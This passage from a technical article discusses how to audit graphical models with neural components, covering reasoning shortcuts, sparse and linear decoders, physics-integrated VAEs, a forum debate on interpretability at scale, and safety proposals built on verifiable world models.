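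Training the two networks separately helps prevent leaks only if the second isn't trained on the first one's outputs. In the parity experiment, the concept network was trained alone, but the leak still occurred because the second network learned from its soft values. If the second network trains on the true concept values, it has no chance to learn what the extra decimals mean, but the model is less accurate. The restricted bird model that got 47.6% right was trained this way.

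More varied tasks can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. In experiments by Marconato and colleagues, models trained on a few digit pairs to predict only the sums had F1 scores of almost zero for the digits. Models trained to predict only the products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained to predict both scored at least 98. But the tasks have to break the symmetry that allows the shortcuts. In the table above, the products leave four assignments because swapping two digits changes neither their sum nor their product. Someone also has to find tasks that depend on the same concepts, which may be difficult outside arithmetic.

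A model can be required to give different concepts different readings, for example by making it reconstruct its input. This takes neither labels nor new tasks, but it doesn't determine which reading belongs to which name. In the three-bit task, it reduces the 65,536 assignments to 576. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) found that models trained on this task with a reconstruction term still learned shortcuts.

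The last remedy is to use the graph to restrict which measurements each latent variable can affect. SE-VAE, a variational autoencoder from 2025, connects each latent variable only to its own group of indicators, the measurements that are supposed to reflect it. Suppose a questionnaire has four questions about anxiety and four about sleep. The "anxiety" variable has arrows only to the first four, and the "sleep" variable only to the others. Whatever the weights, changing "anxiety" alone can't change the model's predictions for the sleep questions. The graph also rules out a rotation that mixes the two variables, because that would require arrows from both variables to all eight questions. Anyone can check the basis for each variable's name by reading its questions.

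This wiring needs no labels for the latent variables, but people must be able to sort the indicators into groups in advance, which they can't do with pixels. It also can't show that the four anxiety questions measure anxiety and not, say, a habit of choosing extreme answers. If people with that habit answer the sleep questions in the same way, the two groups of answers will be correlated. A model with two independent latent variables can't reproduce this correlation, so the auditor can detect the problem in the data. The designer could then add an arrow between the two variables, or a third variable with arrows to all eight questions. The third variable could also absorb some of the anxiety, so the auditor would have to check its name too.

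## Inspecting the neural conditionals, in small models and large ones

A variable can match its name and still have the wrong effect. Even if "rain" records real rainfall, the wetness network may predict drier pavement after a storm. An auditor has to examine the network to find out, and the graph helps by dividing the model into neural conditionals, each with a declared list of inputs and outputs. If the code uses only the declared inputs, the auditor can run the wetness network alone on any rain and sprinkler readings and know that no other variable affects its output.

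### Checking one conditional at a time

The most direct check is to run the network on a grid of inputs. With ten values per input, a network with two parents needs 100 evaluations, and one with ten parents needs 10 billion. At a million evaluations per second, the ten-parent grid would take about three hours, and a twenty-parent grid would take about three million years. A person couldn't read through 10 billion results, but a program could search them for cases where more rain lowers the predicted moisture.

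A grid can also miss odd behaviour between its points, but a small ReLU network can be checked exactly. Each of the 16 hidden units in the wetness network switches on along a straight line in the plane of rain and sprinkler readings. Sixteen lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 regions, and within each region the predicted mean changes at one constant rate with rain and another with sprinkler flow. The auditor can list the regions and check that the rate for rain is never negative. This check covers every possible reading, including downpours heavier than any in the training data, because the outermost regions extend without limit. But the method doesn't scale either. With ten inputs and 200 units, the size of the first layer in the mouse decoder, there can be up to about 24 quadrillion regions before a second layer divides them further.

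The graph also helps an auditor to test the networks against data. If people have measured every variable and no two conditionals share weights, the log-probability of the data is a sum with one term per conditional:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p_{\theta_i}(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Each network's weights appear in only one term, so designers can train each network separately, and auditors can score each one on held-out data. A poor score for wetness points to a problem with the wetness network or its list of parents. Latent variables remove this advantage because their values are inferred using all the networks, so a decoder can learn to compensate for a bad transition network.

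Checking each network separately can also miss errors that build up when the model uses a network repeatedly. Suppose a quantity should stay constant, but the transition network makes it 1% larger at each step. That error is hard to notice in a single prediction, but after 100 steps the quantity is about 2.7 times its correct value.

When a conditional has too many inputs for these methods, the auditor has to study its internal computation. One approach, causal abstraction, tests whether a small causal graph describes what happens inside a network. The MIT doctoral student xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, has recommended it to safety researchers, pointing to work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. An auditor might suspect, for example, that the wetness network first adds up the water from rain and sprinkler, then converts the total to a moisture reading. To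 test this, the auditor runs the network on a rainy day and finds the internal values that seem to encode the total. The auditor then copies those values into a run on a dry day. If the suspicion is right, the second run should output the rainy day's moisture. Success on many pairs of days would support the small graph, but only for the weights the auditor tested, whereas a missing arrow in the model's own graph rules out a direct dependence whatever the weights are.

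Designers can make a conditional easier to inspect by restricting its form. If a network with ten parents is a sum of ten smaller networks, each with one parent, the grid shrinks from 10 billion evaluations to 100. Adding a small network for every pair of parents raises the number to about 4,600. Researchers have measured how much several of these restrictions reduce accuracy.

### Linear decoders for gene expression

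The simplest restriction replaces the decoder network with a matrix. Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, did this for data that record how active each gene is in each cell. They started from scVI, an existing variational autoencoder. In its basic form, it generates the count *y* for gene *g* in cell *n* as follows:

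$$z_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \mu_n = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(z_n)\big), \qquad v_{ng} \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(\theta_g, \mu_{ng}), \qquad y_{ng} \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(s_n v_{ng})$$

The softmax function converts the decoder's outputs to positive shares that sum to one. The gamma distribution adds variation between cells, and *s*ₙ accounts for how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced the cell. In the linear version, *f*(*z*) is *Wz*, where *W* contains one weight for each pair of gene and latent number. The recognition network is still a neural network.

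Suppose a latent variable has a weight of 0.7 for gene A and 0 for gene B. Raising it by 1 roughly doubles the activity of A relative to B in every cell, because e^0.7 is about 2. With a neural decoder, the same step could raise A's activity in one cell and lower it in another.

Svensson and colleagues fitted the linear model with 20 latent numbers to 125,775 cells from 411 mouse embryos. One latent number tracked two genes important for the epiblast, the tissue that develops into the embryo. Another tracked genes for haemoglobin, which red blood cells need. The neural decoder had a lower reconstruction error than every linear version, although the researchers judge that a linear decoder reduces accuracy only slightly. In some versions, they required the latent numbers to be positive and sum to one, so that each cell is a mixture of typical cells. This made the latent numbers easier to interpret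 but increased the error further.

A readable matrix may not be the only one that fits. With a standard normal prior, the rotation ambiguity described earlier also applies to *W*, and each rotation changes the list of genes for each latent number. The version with mixtures rules this out, because a rotation would give some cells negative proportions.

*siVAE* keeps a nonlinear decoder. It adds a second encoder and decoder for the genes, which give each gene a position in a latent space separate from the cells', and a neural network combines the gene's position with the cell's. The model can express more than a linear decoder can, and an analyst can use the gene positions to interpret the cells. But an auditor still has to examine the network that combines the two positions.

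### Sparse decoders

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, keep the neural decoder but let each observed feature depend on only a few latent numbers. Feature *j* of observation *i* follows

$$x_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f_\theta(w_j \odot z_i)_j,\ \sigma_j^2\big)$$

The selector *w*ⱼ has one weight per latent number. A weight of zero blocks that number from reaching feature *j*, which removes an arrow from the graph. Training sets the selectors' weights, and a prior pushes most of them toward zero.

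In a synthetic test, two correlated factors determined seven features through functions such as 3*z*₁², 6 sin *z*₂ and 7*z*₁*z*₂. The sparse model started with five latent numbers and correctly stopped using three. An ordinary variational autoencoder recovered one factor fairly well and missed the other. Six of the seven features depend on a single factor, so an auditor who knows the selectors and tries 10 values per latent number can check each of those six with 10 evaluations and the seventh with 100. A decoder in which every feature depends on all five latent numbers would need 100,000 evaluations.

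This restriction improved the fit, but the linear decoder did not. The table shows negative log-likelihoods on held-out data (lower is better). Non-negative matrix factorization is a readable linear method.

| Model | Movie ratings | Word counts in paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse decoder | 170.9 | 245.0 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 175.9 | 252.6 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 198.6 | 267.2 |

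The sparse decoder also did better when the factors were correlated differently in the test data than in training. It probably succeeded because the restriction is roughly true of these data, since most words belong to few topics and most films to few genres. The restriction would not suit photographs, where a given pixel can show anything. The method is also slower, because each training step runs the decoder once per feature, or 300 times for the movie ratings.

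The missing arrows help with identifiability too. Moran and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, the data determine each latent number separately, up to order and an invertible change of scale. The main condition is that each latent number has at least two "anchor" features that depend on it alone and in the same way. Their synthetic test doesn't strictly meet this condition, because no two of the seven features respond identically to a factor, but the method still recovered both factors. The change of scale can be nonlinear, so an auditor can interpret each latent number but not the distances between its values.

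An auditor should confirm that the selector weights are exactly zero where the graph has no arrow. A weight of 0.001 still matters if the network's first layer multiplies it by 1,000.

Short lists of features make names easier to check, but more than one name can fit the same list. In the movie data, the four films with the largest weights on one latent number were three *Star Wars* films and an *Indiana Jones* film. Moran and colleagues describe them as science fiction blockbusters from the 1980s, but *Indiana Jones* is an adventure series, and "made by Lucasfilm" would fit all four.

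### Physics equations with a neural correction

A designer who knows part of the mechanism can write that part as an equation and let a network learn the rest. Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, use a pendulum with angle ϑ, friction and an outside force *u*:

$$\frac{d^2\vartheta}{dt^2} + \omega^2 \sin\vartheta + \xi\frac{d\vartheta}{dt} - u(t) = 0$$

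The decoder contains the first two terms, with a latent variable replacing ω, which sets how fast the pendulum swings. One neural network has to supply the friction and the force, and a second can adjust the solution.

Without further restrictions, the data don't determine the latent variable. Suppose the true ω is 2, so the second term is 4 sin ϑ. If the model infers ω = 1 instead, its equation contributes only sin ϑ, but the network can add the missing 3 sin ϑ, leaving the predicted motion and the likelihood unchanged.

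Takeishi and Kalousis therefore penalize the difference between the full model and a version that uses only physics. When the correction is added to the equation and the noise is Gaussian, part of this penalty is proportional to the average squared size of the correction. In the example, the penalty favors ω = 2, because the network then has less to add. They also generate motions from the physics alone with known values of ω, and train the recognition network to recover those values.

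The table shows average absolute errors on simulated test data. In the second system, a substance spreads and drifts, but the equation covers only the spreading.

| Decoder | Pendulum: reconstruction | Pendulum: ω | Spreading: reconstruction | Spreading: diffusion coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0.438 | None | 0.0396 | None |
| Physics only | 1.55 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.0103 |
| Both, no penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 | 0.0404 | 0.258 |
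| Both, with penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.0437 | 0.0095 |

The two combined models of the pendulum reconstruct its motion about equally well, but the one without penalties has an average error of 1.04 in ω, whose typical value is about 2.15. An auditor who checked only the fit would miss this error. Most of the improvement in ω comes from the penalty on the correction, since removing only that penalty raised the error to 0.889. In the second system, the penalties slightly worsened reconstruction, but finer tuning reduced the reconstruction error to 0.0390 while keeping the coefficient accurate.

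The penalty selects the split that leaves the least for the network to do, which may not be the true split. If the real outside force included a part proportional to sin ϑ, training would tend to attribute that part to ω. An auditor can switch off the correction and measure how much the predictions change, but needs independent measurements of ω to confirm that the latent variable represents it. *Physics-informed Variational Autoencoders for Improved Robustness to Environmental Factors of Variation* (2022) addresses the same balancing problem in a model that classifies aerial images taken at many wavelengths.

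### The dispute about scale

These restrictions work for models of a pendulum or of a few hundred genes, films or words. Much of the Alignment Forum discussion of Wentworth's post, discussed above, is about whether readable structure would still help in a model large enough for general intelligence.

One commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that structure limits what a system can compute. A system built on a large Bayesian network, a graphical model like the pavement example, produces its answers with a known inference algorithm. The commenter says researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on some huge graph, even if they couldn't interpret the graph. Someone who builds the graphical model directly knows from the start what kind of inference the system performs.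 A reply accepts part of this but objects that Bayesian networks and neural networks are both circuits, in which each part receives input from only some others.

The argument is weaker for models with neural conditionals, because we know which variables each network can use but not what it computes from them. A recognition network also replaces the known inference algorithm with another learned function. The structured variational autoencoder keeps more of the advantage because it still uses message passing to combine the evidence.

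A second argument is that a probabilistic program may need fewer parameters than a neural network for the same task. One commenter considers this plausible but thinks the absolute numbers matter more than the ratio. Five parameters are clearly easier to understand than 5,000, but nobody can read either a trillion or a quadrillion. Another commenter doubts that flexible probabilistic programs would be much smaller, and thinks a model can be much smaller only if people understand the process well enough to constrain it, as in physics, or if the data are too noisy to support anything more complex. The pendulum is an example of the first case. The number of nodes is also a poor measure of size when the conditionals are neural networks. In the mouse model, for example, the decoder has over 1,100 times as many parameters as the linear dynamics.

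Supporters of training each part for its own task, such as finding lane markings for a self-driving car, expect the parts to be easier to check. The commenter who makes this case also acknowledges that training the whole system at once is powerful, so giving it up may greatly reduce performance. Engineers could recover some speed by training a fast network to imitate a slow, structured system, but the fast network would bring back some of the original problems. Designers can train graphical models with neural conditionals part by part when all the variables are measured, but not when the important ones are latent.

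The most pessimistic commenter imagines a program that learns a generative model of the whole world, from the colour of tires to fashion rules and tricks for solving mathematical problems. Such a model could have billions of unnamed nodes. Even at one minute per node, reading a billion of them would take more than 8,000 working years.

xuan replied that structure and names are separate problems. Researchers can restrict a learning system to programs made of meaningful parts, such as pen strokes for handwritten characters. In another of xuan's examples, a system learns programs that describe time series, and an analyst can read from them whether a series has a trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. Language models might then supply the missing names, as they already do for computer code that someone has deliberately obscured. The pessimist accepted the small examples but doubted that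 the approach would work for a model a billion times more complicated. It is hard to see, for instance, what English labels would fit the intuitions of a leading physicist.

gwern put the pessimistic view most bluntly: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." xuan replied by citing the hand-built simulators mentioned earlier, Unity and GLEAMviz, and Pixar's image-rendering software, RenderMan. Perhaps no one person understands all of any one of these programs, but xuan considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models. The pessimist agreed that gwern had exaggerated and proposed replacing "useful" with "sufficient for AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

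The simulators refute gwern's claim as stated, but they are weak evidence about learned models. Programmers divide a simulator into modules and document what each one does, so a reader can understand one module without reading the rest. A learned graph shows how its nodes are connected but comes with no documentation. Even programs written by people can be hard to read. Baez (2024), in *Agent-Based Models (Part 5)*, complains that many epidemic models are large programs "opaque to everyone but their creators".

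Researchers still disagree about how far the structured approach can go. A talk announced by Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2026) suggested that probabilistic programming could make AI far more efficient and controllable than large neural models. The supporting figures include programs with about a twentieth as many lines as expert handwritten code, and hardware that uses 100 to 10,000 times less power. Neither figure measures whether people could read a large model learned this way. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that the difficulty of reading today's models has little to do with deep learning and that a better alternative probably isn't possible.

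### Safety proposals that rely on inspectable world models

Some proposals for safe AI depend on the outcome of this dispute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers to provide quantitative guarantees for dangerous systems. In its approach, a world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The AI itself can remain unreadable, but people must be able to trust the world model.

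Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to human-made ones |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
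| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

The scale has no separate place for a readable graph with neural conditionals. A deep state-space model trained on video would probably be at Level 1, since its graph gives little information about what the latent states contain. A graph of named causes could reach Level 3, but only if the networks as well as the arrows are "fully audited". The methods described above make this realistic for conditionals with one or two parents. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having language models write probabilistic programs as world models. These programs might reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

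Their separate scale for safety specifications does cover neural parts. At Level 4 of 7, the specification is a logical formula, but uninterpreted networks connect some of its concepts to the physical world. If a network is used to identify pedestrians, a reasoning shortcut like the one in the earlier driving example could make the proof worthless. At Level 5, people audit every part of the specification.

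Human behaviour is especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it can be both readable and highly accurate. They propose replacing detailed predictions with a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must consider. For example, a car's world model could assume that a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The car then has to avoid the 6-metre radius around the pedestrian that they could reach in two seconds. Anyone can read and challenge that assumption, but it may make the car too cautious to be useful on a busy street.

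The guarantee also requires an estimate of how often the world model is wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. For a neural transition with many inputs, an auditor would struggle to establish even this value of ε, because tests cover few of the possible states and the AI may bring about untested ones.

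Dalrymple and colleagues respond to critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But the AI's own model could be a neural network that nobody can audit, so this argument doesn't settle the dispute about readability.

*AI and World Models* (2026) is stricter, arguing that developers should build world models from symbolic AI or established software methods, not neural networks, because otherwise nobody can prove that the models have useful properties. This would exclude every model with neural conditionals, however clear its graph. The paper also requires the world model to cover the social and mental worlds, where Dalrymple and colleagues expect readability and accuracy to conflict most severely.

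*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. It traces errors through a six-stage cycle in which a system receives data, updates its internal state, predicts what might happen, chooses a plan, acts, and learns from the result. The factorization of a state-space model describes parts of the first three stages. Planning usually happens outside the factorization and can make small faults in the networks more dangerous. A planner compares many possible actions and chooses the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to favor actions whose results the transition network overestimates. An auditor who tests that network only on ordinary sequences may never see the states that the planner's choices lead to.
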